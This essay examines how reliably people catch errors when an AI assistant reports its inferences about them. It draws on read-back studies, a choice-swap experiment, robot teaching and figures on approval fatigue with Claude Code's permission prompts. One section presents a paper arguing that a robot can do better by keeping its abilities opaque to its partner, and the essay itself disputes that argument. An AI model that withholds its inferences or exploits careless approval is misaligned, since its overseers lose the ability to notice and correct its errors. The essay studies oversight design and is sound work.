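Air traffic control has a routine closer to a report. A controller gives an instruction, the pilot reads it back, and the controller listens for mistakes. The read-back shows how the pilot understood the instruction, whereas "roger" alone would give the controller nothing to check.

*An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1994) examined 8,444 messages from ten American control towers. Pilots read back 19 of them wrongly, most often by confusing left and right runways with the same number. Controllers failed to notice seven of these errors (37%). With so few errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 62%.

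*Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition to Increase ATM Safety* (Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues, 2021) collects figures from several studies on how often controllers catch wrong read-backs. Controllers handling aircraft between airports caught 90%, tower controllers 63%, and those guiding aircraft in to land 50%. Controllers seem to catch fewer when they have more messages to handle in the same time.

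*Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) cites a much worse figure, from a study in which controllers left 92% of wrong read-backs uncorrected. That study also counted 6% of read-backs as wrong, compared with 1% or less in the earlier ones, so a difference in method may explain the gap. Most read-backs differ from the instruction in some way that doesn't matter. In one exchange, a pilot left out a right turn and the controller let it pass, perhaps because the airport map made the turn obvious. Users might also let "You like short emails" pass if it seems close enough, even when it leaves out a condition that matters later.

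Unlike users, controllers are trained to listen for errors and only have to compare the read-back with an instruction they gave seconds earlier. *Lessons Learned in ATCO2* (2023) describes an automatic check that caught 81% of wrong read-backs in recordings of real flights. No such check can tell whether "wants short emails" is what a user meant by picking a draft, because the user never put it into words. But a controller may be talking to many aircraft at once, while a user can usually take a moment to read a sentence.

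Hospitals also use read-backs, for instance when a laboratory telephones an urgent test result. *Critical values notification*, a 2015 survey of Nigerian laboratories, found that nine of the 38 that telephoned such results had a read-back policy. *Introducing standardized “readbacks” to improve patient safety in surgery* (2012) surveyed 92 staff at an American hospital, who mostly agreed that read-backs reduce errors but saw lack of time as a barrier. Neither survey measured how many errors read-backs catch.

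*Opioid Room of Horrors* (2025) measured error detection in a simulation of giving medication, not in read-backs. Only 55% of staff noticed a documented allergy, 60% noticed that the patient's wristband and record had different names, and 63% noticed that a drug had expired. The typical participant carried out one of seven recommended double-checks. Evidently, having the right information available did not ensure that people looked at it.

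### Accepting a choice they never made

The most worrying evidence comes from people who give feedback to train language models. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 online workers read pairs of AI responses, pick the better one, and explain their choice on the next page. In four trials per person, that page showed the response they had rejected, labeled as their choice. People noticed the swap in only 9% of these 200 trials, and 39 of the 50 never noticed.

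This is close to the simplest possible false report, since it concerns something the person did moments earlier. In one trial, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose an answer about the planet Venus, then saw the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate.

Some explanations did fit the response that the person had originally chosen, so people may have remembered it without realising anything was wrong. Others may have noticed and said nothing. Nine participants described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards but hadn't objected to any swaps at the time. A system that records only whether people object would treat all of them as agreeing. It couldn't identify them by their haste either, because explanations of swapped choices were about as long as the others and took about as much time.

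A false report would probably fool users less easily than the experiment suggests. The workers had no personal stake in the responses, could no longer see the two side by side, and had to justify the choice instead of saying whether it was right. Wu cites earlier experiments in which people noticed 33–50% of reversals of their moral or political attitudes, compared with 13% when researchers swapped photographs of faces. People may well notice a mistake about their taste in emails more often than one about which of two answers about Lucifer they chose.

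| What people had to notice | Share noticed |
|---|---|
| Robot about to misplace a shape | About 89–97% |
| Wrong read-back, aircraft between airports | 90% |
| Wrong read-back, control tower | 63% |
| Four planted medication problems | 55–63% each |
| Wrong read-back, aircraft coming in to land | 50% |
| Own moral or political attitude reversed | 33–50% |
| Chosen face swapped | 13% |
| Chosen AI response swapped | 9% |

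The settings differ too much for exact comparison, but people generally did best when they could check against something definite, such as a colour or an instruction they had just given. To check a report about a preference, people often have to rely on their own memory or self-knowledge, as in the lower rows.

People who are paying attention can also misjudge an inference because they are mistaken about their own preferences. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) found that people often cited quality and personalisation when discussing their preferences, but neither predicted which emails they wanted AI help with. The paper suggests that it sounds more professional to want help with urgent emails than to want to avoid mental effort. A user might therefore sincerely approve "You want help when you're short of time" and reject a less flattering inference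 that is true.

People who notice a mistake don't always correct it. In interviews for *Through Their Eyes* (2025), people discussed what AI models inferred about them from their social media videos. Some thought the model would retain its errors and felt they had to correct them. Others considered the errors harmless and ignored them.

### What a "yes" is worth

Suppose 90% of an assistant's inferences are right, and users approve 98% of the right ones. If they also approve 10% of the wrong ones, Bayes' rule gives the probability that an approved inference is right:

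0.90 × 0.98 / (0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.10) ≈ 99%

If they approve 60% of the wrong ones, the result is only about 94%. The table also shows the rates at which Cardosi's controllers and Wu's participants let errors through, and what a "no" would mean in each case.

| Wrong inferences approved | Probability the inference is right after "yes" | After "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 17% |
| 37% | 96% | 22% |
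| 60% | 94% | 31% |
| 91% | 91% | 67% |

In the last row, the assistant learns almost nothing from a "yes". Even among the "no" answers, more than half would be mistaken rejections of correct inferences, because users would reject so few of the wrong ones. In the other rows, a "no" shifts the probability far more than a "yes" does, so an assistant should usually change its belief much more after a "no".

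The approval rate doesn't show how carefully people check. In this example, users who let 10% of wrong inferences through approve 89% of all reports, while those who let 60% through approve 94%. A company that saw approval rise from 89% to 94% might conclude that its assistant had improved, even if its users had only become less careful.

The danger increases if the assistant asks again. Suppose it assumes that users approve only 10% of wrong inferences, and treats each answer as independent evidence. After three approvals of "You want short emails", it would be 99.99% sure. But if the user overlooked the same mistake each time, the second and third approvals added no evidence, and the probability that the inference is right is still 94%. If the user actually wants formality and starts picking long formal drafts over short casual ones, an assistant in the earlier email model that was 94%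 sure would change its mind after two such choices, while one that was 99.99% sure would need five.

Wojtowicz and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. On moral dilemmas, their live system gave people's edits a strength (μ) of 2, but the best predictions nearly always came from values between 0.01 and 1. In the version where people could re-grade statements, the system also preselected a grade, so anyone who left it unchanged counted as agreeing with it, whether or not they had read it.

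Wu shows how such errors could go unnoticed in a trained model. When Wu reversed 10% of the choices in a training set, a reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. To halve the average gap between a model's scores for preferred and rejected responses, Wu had to reverse 16% or 33% of the choices, depending on the model. Reversing close calls did much more damage. The language models Wu tested were also more likely to accept a false account of their choice if their original preference was weak. If people are the same, they would be most likely to miss false reports about close calls, where errors do the most harm.

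Companies could measure how well people check reports by occasionally and knowingly showing them a false one. They would have to tell people afterwards and restore the correct inference. Even then, the test isn't entirely harmless. Wu cites experiments in which people who had accepted a swapped face as their own choice carried that preference into later decisions. A mistaken report could likewise shift a user's taste towards the mistake, and the user would then sincerely approve of it.

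### When a report makes checking worse

Reports can also make people read later drafts less carefully. Suppose a user who gets no reports would discover half of an assistant's wrong inferences by reading its drafts. With reports, the user catches some errors immediately, but after approving an inference, they discover only 20% of the remaining errors in later drafts. If they catch 40% of wrong reports, the total is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 52%, which is barely better than the 50% they would find without reports. If they catch only 9%, as in Wu's experiment, the total falls to 27%. In this example, users have to catch more than 37.5% of wrong reports to find more errors than they would without reports.

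False reassurance occurs when people become more confident although the inference is no better. Nobody has measured how often reports of inferences cause it, but there are signs of the effect. People preferred film profiles that included their edits even when the edits didn't make the profiles better at predicting their choices. Zheng and colleagues found that clarifying questions led people to check an assistant's responses less carefully.

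Giving a reason with the report can show the user how weak the evidence is, as in the earlier example of the shorter recipe, but it can also make a wrong inference more convincing. Wu's participants found reasons to prefer a response they had just rejected, so many people would probably accept a plausible reason if the assistant supplied one. Reasons are most useful when they point to something the user can check, such as a particular request.

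### Questions that are harder to wave through

An assistant could ask users to choose from four descriptions, such as "short", "formal", "friendly" and "detailed", instead of asking for a yes or no. The descriptions would appear in random order, without marking the one it believes. Suppose the inference is right 90% of the time, and 40% of users read carefully and always answer correctly. The rest approve anything or, given four options, pick one at random. A "yes" then raises the probability that the inference is right from 90% to 94%, while choosing the matching description from the four raises it to 97%.

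However, the random answers also make disagreement less informative. In this example, only careful readers answer "no" to a yes-or-no question, so a "no" always means the inference is wrong. When a user picks a different description from four options, the inference is still right 83% of the time, because the user may be clicking at random. The four-option format therefore works best if it also gets more people to read.

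The evidence is mixed on whether offering people several answers helps them notice a wrong inference. Letting people re-grade statements, which gives them several options, worked better than letting them only keep or remove statements, but only for films. However, the system had selected a grade in advance, so an experiment with no default answer would be a fairer test.

Another option is to have people predict what the system will do. Liu and colleagues asked participants which target the robot had inferred and could score the answers against what it had actually inferred. An answer like "yes, it understood me" might only express trust. But people who trust the system will predict that it will do what they want, so they will discover a mistake only if they then see what it does.

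For example, suppose an assistant has inferred "wants short emails" about a user who wants formal ones. It could ask what the user expects from its next draft to a landlord. The user might answer "something formal" and then see two casual lines. The mismatch would expose the error, even if the user would have approved the statement "wants short emails." But if the draft were both short and formal, it would match the user's prediction and the error would go unnoticed.

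People could also correct a concrete example. The high detection rate in the study by Wang and colleagues suggests that people are good at this when they can see the outcome and know what it should be. Wang's participants did not have to judge an abstract statement such as "the robot has learned to match colours". But a concrete example isn't sufficient. Wu's participants also saw one, a complete response, and still accepted it as their choice. Unlike the people supervising the robot, they had no clear standard to compare it with, and nobody had asked them to look for mistakes.

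An email draft probably falls in between. Users may not know whether they "like formality", but they can often tell that they would never send a particular sentence to their landlord. As with predictions, the draft can help users notice a wrong inference only if the inference visibly changes it.

The assistant still has to interpret the user's edit, but it could state its revised inference next to the edited draft. The user could then check the wording of that inference against the change they just made.

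## When is a report worth the interruption?

Four-way questions, predictions and annotated drafts all take more effort from a user than a simple notice does. An email assistant that used them after every message might catch more wrong inferences at first, but many users would soon ignore them or switch them off. Each report takes seconds to read, and the user then needs time to get back to work. People may also feel that the system is controlling the conversation, and someone in a hurry may mistakenly change an inference that was right.

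### What constant questions did to teachers

Roboticists encountered these drawbacks early. Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz, in *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, treated questions as a natural way to show a teacher what the robot was uncertain about. Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, then tested how often the robot should ask. They had 24 people teach a humanoid robot, Simon, to recognise arrangements of paper shapes, such as a "house" made of a pink triangle on top of any square.

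Everyone first taught a version of Simon that asked no questions. They then taught three versions that did. One asked after every example, one asked only when the teacher's examples had become uninformative, and one asked only when the teacher invited a question.

Some teachers felt bombarded or sidelined by the constant questions. On a scale from 1 (the teacher has complete control) to 7 (Simon does), teachers rated constant questions 4.46 on average, higher than any other schedule. When they had to choose between questions on request and occasional questions, two thirds chose questions on request. Some found the occasional questions confusing because the timing seemed random.

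Despite the complaints, teachers rated constant questions the easiest way to teach, and they answered a larger share of them than under the other schedules. All three schedules were better than asking nothing. When Simon asked no questions, only six of the 24 teachers taught it the exact rule, and people overestimated what it had learned. When it did ask, they underestimated what it had learned and kept teaching after it had finished learning, so the questions saved no significant time.

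Simon learned about equally well under all three schedules, so teachers who wanted fewer questions could have fewer with little loss in learning. But the sessions were short and the robot was new, and someone who uses an assistant every day for a year may have less patience for questions.

### How approval wears out

Much more evidence about repeated interruptions now comes from AI agents that ask permission before they act. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has traditionally asked before it runs a command or changes a file. A permission prompt concerns an action rather than an inference about what someone wants, but like a report, it requires the person to stop, read, and approve or object. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

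According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. That proves little by itself, because most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and, once per session, replaced a prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

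Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check. The testers had less to lose because they weren't working on their own projects, and those who reached 50 prompts may have differed from those who finished sooner. Even so, the drop is large enough to take seriously.

People's own accounts are consistent with this. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 21% said they approved by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. In a small study from *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 users said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found automatic approval in 80 of them. Some users had turned prompts off to avoid answering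 hundreds per session.

A prompt's content may matter as much as its frequency. Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of plans. A plan shows how the agent has understood the task, so it is more like a report of an inference than a permission prompt is. Plans may also be wrong more often than single commands, so the difference in rejection rates may not be due to attention alone.

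*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found no sign that people who saw fewer prompts read each one more carefully. In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some approved every action individually, while others first set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for actions such as spending money or deleting things.

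The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but people who used them blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and usually approved the overreach when the agent asked. The rules didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting them. The two groups differed in more than the number of prompts, so the study can't isolate the effect of having fewer prompts.

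Approvals from tired users can also corrupt what a system learns. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference. The extra approvals may add no evidence, as with the user who approved the same mistake three times.

### A rule for when to report

A simple rule can weigh these costs against the benefit. Report an inference if

p × c × H > (1 − p) × e × H + t

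Here p is the chance that the inference is wrong, c is the chance that the user catches a wrong inference, and H is the number of minutes lost if an error is left in place. e is the chance that the user wrongly changes a correct inference, and t is the time the report takes. The left side is the time the report saves on average, and the right side is the time lost to wrong edits and reading.

Take some invented figures. The user catches 60% of errors, an error costs 10 minutes, the user spoils 2% of correct inferences, and a report takes 0.1 minutes, or six seconds. Rearranging the rule gives the lowest p at which a report pays:

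p > (e + t/H) / (c + e)

With these figures the threshold is about 5%. The table changes one figure at a time.

| Change to the invented figures | Report if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| User catches 20% of errors | 14% |
| User needs another half-minute to get back to work | 13% |
| User spoils 10% of correct inferences | 16% |
| An error costs 1 minute | 19% |
| An error costs 1,000 minutes | 3% |

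The threshold depends heavily on the catch rate. With the rates from Anthropic's test instead of the invented 60%, it would be about 16% early in a session and 43% after 50 prompts. A report therefore has a drawback that t leaves out, because it may make the user less attentive to the next one.

The catch rate, c, should also include only errors that the user wouldn't have found without the report. In an earlier example, reports raised the share of errors that users found from 50% to just 52%, so c would be 0.02. A report would then be worth the interruption only if the inference had more than a 75% chance of being wrong.

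H, the time lost to a wrong inference, depends on how often the system will use that inference. If a wrong greeting takes six seconds to fix and would appear in 100 emails, fixing them all takes 10 minutes. If it would appear in only one email, fixing it takes no longer than reading the report.

### The case for a silent robot

*Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* (Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey, 2023) argues that a robot can sometimes help its partner more by withholding information. In the paper's model, a person and a robot pursue the same goal, but the person doesn't know the robot's abilities. The robot is either "capable" or "confused", and a confused robot can do only part of the task. A robot is opaque if the person ends up with the same belief about it whichever type it is.

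In their simplest example, a person and a robot share a position on a line two units long. A block at the left end is worth 1 point, and one at the right end is worth 2. They start at 0.6 and have five moves. In each move, the person can shift the shared position by 0.2 and the robot can shift it by 0.1. A capable robot can push either way, but a confused one can only push left. The person initially believes there is a 20% chance that the robot is capable.

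If the person knew the robot was capable, both would push right and reach the better block in time. Without knowing this, the person can expect only 0.4 points (0.2 × 2) from pushing right throughout, but is certain to get 1 point by pushing left. The robot could reveal its ability by pushing right while the person waits, but that would bring them only to 0.7, and four more moves together would end at 1.9, just short of the better block.

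The person could gamble instead and push right immediately. This would be worthwhile if they could identify the robot from its first move, because they would still have time to turn back. But if the first move raised their estimate only from 20% to 30%, going right would seem to be worth 0.6 points, so they would turn left anyway. If the person learns this slowly, both types of robot do best by going left from the start, and the person never finds out which type it was.

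To find the best behaviour in general, Sagheb and colleagues calculate the value of every combination of position s and belief b:

V(s, b) = r(s) + max Σ b(θ) × V(s′, b′)

The reward at the current position is r(s), and θ is the robot's type. The sum averages over the types according to the person's belief, and the maximum is over the moves that the person and each type of robot could make. The position and belief after the next move are s′ and b′. In simulations, opaque behaviour was best from more starting points when the interaction was short or the person learned slowly. Transparent behaviour did better in longer interactions.

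The researchers then tested the idea by having 30 people share control of a simulated car online for three moves at a time, and 13 build towers of blocks with a real robot arm. Both groups scored higher with opaque robots. The tower builders identified the robot's type 75% of the time when it was transparent and 48% of the time, about chance, when it was opaque. Neither group clearly preferred one kind of robot.

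The tower game's scoring favoured the opaque robot. Participants gained half a point for choosing the same size of block as the robot and lost half a point for a mismatch, but a taller block earned only a tenth of a point. An opaque robot picked the same block whatever its type, so it was easy to match, and matching it was worth much more than knowing what else it could lift.

A more basic objection is that, in the model, the person and the robot both know the reward function, and each knows that the other shares it. A robot that learns from feedback can't assume this. If it has wrongly inferred that the person wants the left-hand block, staying silent is more efficient, but the robot delivers the wrong block. Reporting an inference is meant to check whether the two share a goal, so the result doesn't justify hiding inferences about what someone wants.

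Its two conditions still matter for the reporting rule. In a short interaction, the system may use an inference only once, so H is small. If an error wastes half a minute and the other invented figures stay the same, the threshold rises to about 35%. A person who is slow to understand a report will catch fewer errors, which lowers c. A robot can also finish an urgent movement before reporting what it inferred.

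### Choosing what to report, and when

Suppose an email assistant makes 100 inferences in a month. Six of the 20 it is unsure about are wrong, and so are four of the 80 it is sure about. Suppose the user catches 60% of errors when there are about 20 reports but only 20% when there are 100. The table applies these and the rule's other invented figures to three schedules, and the results are averages.

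| Schedule | Reports | Errors caught | Correct inferences spoiled | Net time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every inference | 100 | 2.0 | 1.8 | −8 minutes |
| Uncertain ones only | 20 | 3.6 | 0.3 | 31 minutes |
| Uncertain ones and five others at random | 25 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 31 minutes |

Reporting everything wastes time here because the user stops reading carefully. If the user stayed as careful with 100 reports as with 20, reporting everything would save 32 minutes, hardly more than reporting only the uncertain inferences. Yan's results are a reason to also check the opposite assumption, that the user reads carelessly even when there are few reports. If the user caught only 20% of errors with 20 reports, reporting only the uncertain inferences would still save seven minutes.

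Robot learning has moved in the same direction. Habibian and colleagues note that asking a person for feedback in every round of learning soon becomes impractically slow, so some methods ask only when the robot is uncertain. In their review of robot teaching, Dallas and colleagues conclude that the timing of people's input affects performance more than the amount.

A system should also consider the consequences of an error. A preference that will affect every email is more worth reporting than one about a single invitation. Many people already give riskier requests more attention. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% of practitioners said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identified screening by risk as the only approach claimed to offer both low fatigue and high security,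 but found no product using it.

Claude Code's auto mode, now the default for many users, has an automatic check that lets safe commands through and blocks risky ones. In Anthropic's test, it stopped 89% of the dangerous commands that testers saw, although Willison, a software developer, points out that it missed the other 11%. A similar check could screen an assistant's inferences for possible harm, though not for accuracy.

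Periodic summaries avoid breaking into a task, but the interval is difficult to choose. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *When Should Users Check?* for agents that carry out long tasks. In a preliminary study, seven of eight people disliked waiting until the end to check an agent's work, but checking every step was tedious. The researchers then built a model that places checkpoints to minimise the expected total time, including the time to find a mistake, correct it and redo later steps. Of 48 people who tried it, 39 preferred these checkpoints to a single check at the end, and tasks took about 14% less time.

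A wrong inference about a preference is like a mistake early in a task, because everything that relies on it may need redoing. If an assistant writes 10 emails a day and sends a summary every week, a new error will affect about 35 emails on average before the user can see it. That may be acceptable for greetings but not for what the assistant tells clients about prices.

A log interrupts nobody if people open it only when they want to. It suits users who want control, as most of Simon's teachers did, but some of those teachers forgot to ask for questions. Figures from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggest that people move towards this kind of oversight with experience. New users let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9%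 of turns compared with 5% for new users.

They were evidently still watching and stepped in when something looked wrong. A log helps at that point because the user can trace a strange draft back to the inference behind it. It helps little with an inference that has not yet affected anything the user can see. A log takes little effort to keep, so an assistant could keep one whatever else it does.

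### Errors that the system is sure about

Reporting only uncertain inferences has the same weakness as asking questions only when in doubt, because the system itself estimates p. The email assistant with no measure of formality is 98% sure that its user wants short emails. It would put p at 2%, below the 5% threshold, and report nothing. This would be true no matter how harmful an error would be, because with the invented rates for catching and spoiling, the threshold never falls below about 3%. The assistant would still ask about minor doubts, so the user might reasonably take its silence about length to mean it had understood.

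Yan built software with the same weakness. It uses a language model to label an agent's tools by their consequences, such as spending or deleting, and then applies the user's rules. The software asks the user when the model has low confidence in a label, but if the model is confidently wrong, the software applies the wrong rule without asking. On 100 new tools, including many that Yan chose because they were ambiguous or high-stakes, the model's main label agreed with human annotators 90% of the time.

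Agents that stop to ask when unsure also have to judge when to interrupt. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests it can sometimes recognize when it is uncertain. But Anthropic cautions that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

Random spot checks can reveal mistakes in inferences the system is confident about. The assistant picks a few of these inferences at random and reports them like any others. In the schedule table, five such checks a month left the net saving unchanged, because 5% of the confident inferences were wrong, roughly the rate at which a report breaks even.

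These checks find few errors directly, because each confident error has a one in 16 chance of selection in a given month and the user may still miss it. They are mainly useful for measuring how far the assistant's confidence can be trusted. If 2% of its confident inferences were wrong, as the assistant estimates, users would reject about 3.2% of those it checked, compared with about 4.9% if 5% were wrong. Both figures include correct inferences that users reject by mistake.

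Telling these rates apart reliably would take roughly 900 checks. At five a month, one user would need 15 years, but 180 users could supply them in a month. If the rejections were concentrated among inferences about length, the company could have the assistant report those inferences even when it was sure. Replies such as "No, I like them formal" would also show which feature was missing.

The measurement works only if people read the checks. If they caught 5% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did late in a session, the two rejection rates would be about 2.1% and 2.2%, and no practical number of checks would be enough to tell them apart. So it makes sense to keep spot checks rare and show them when the user isn't busy. A company could also check inferences more often when a mistake would do more harm, as long as it corrects for this when estimating the overall error rate.
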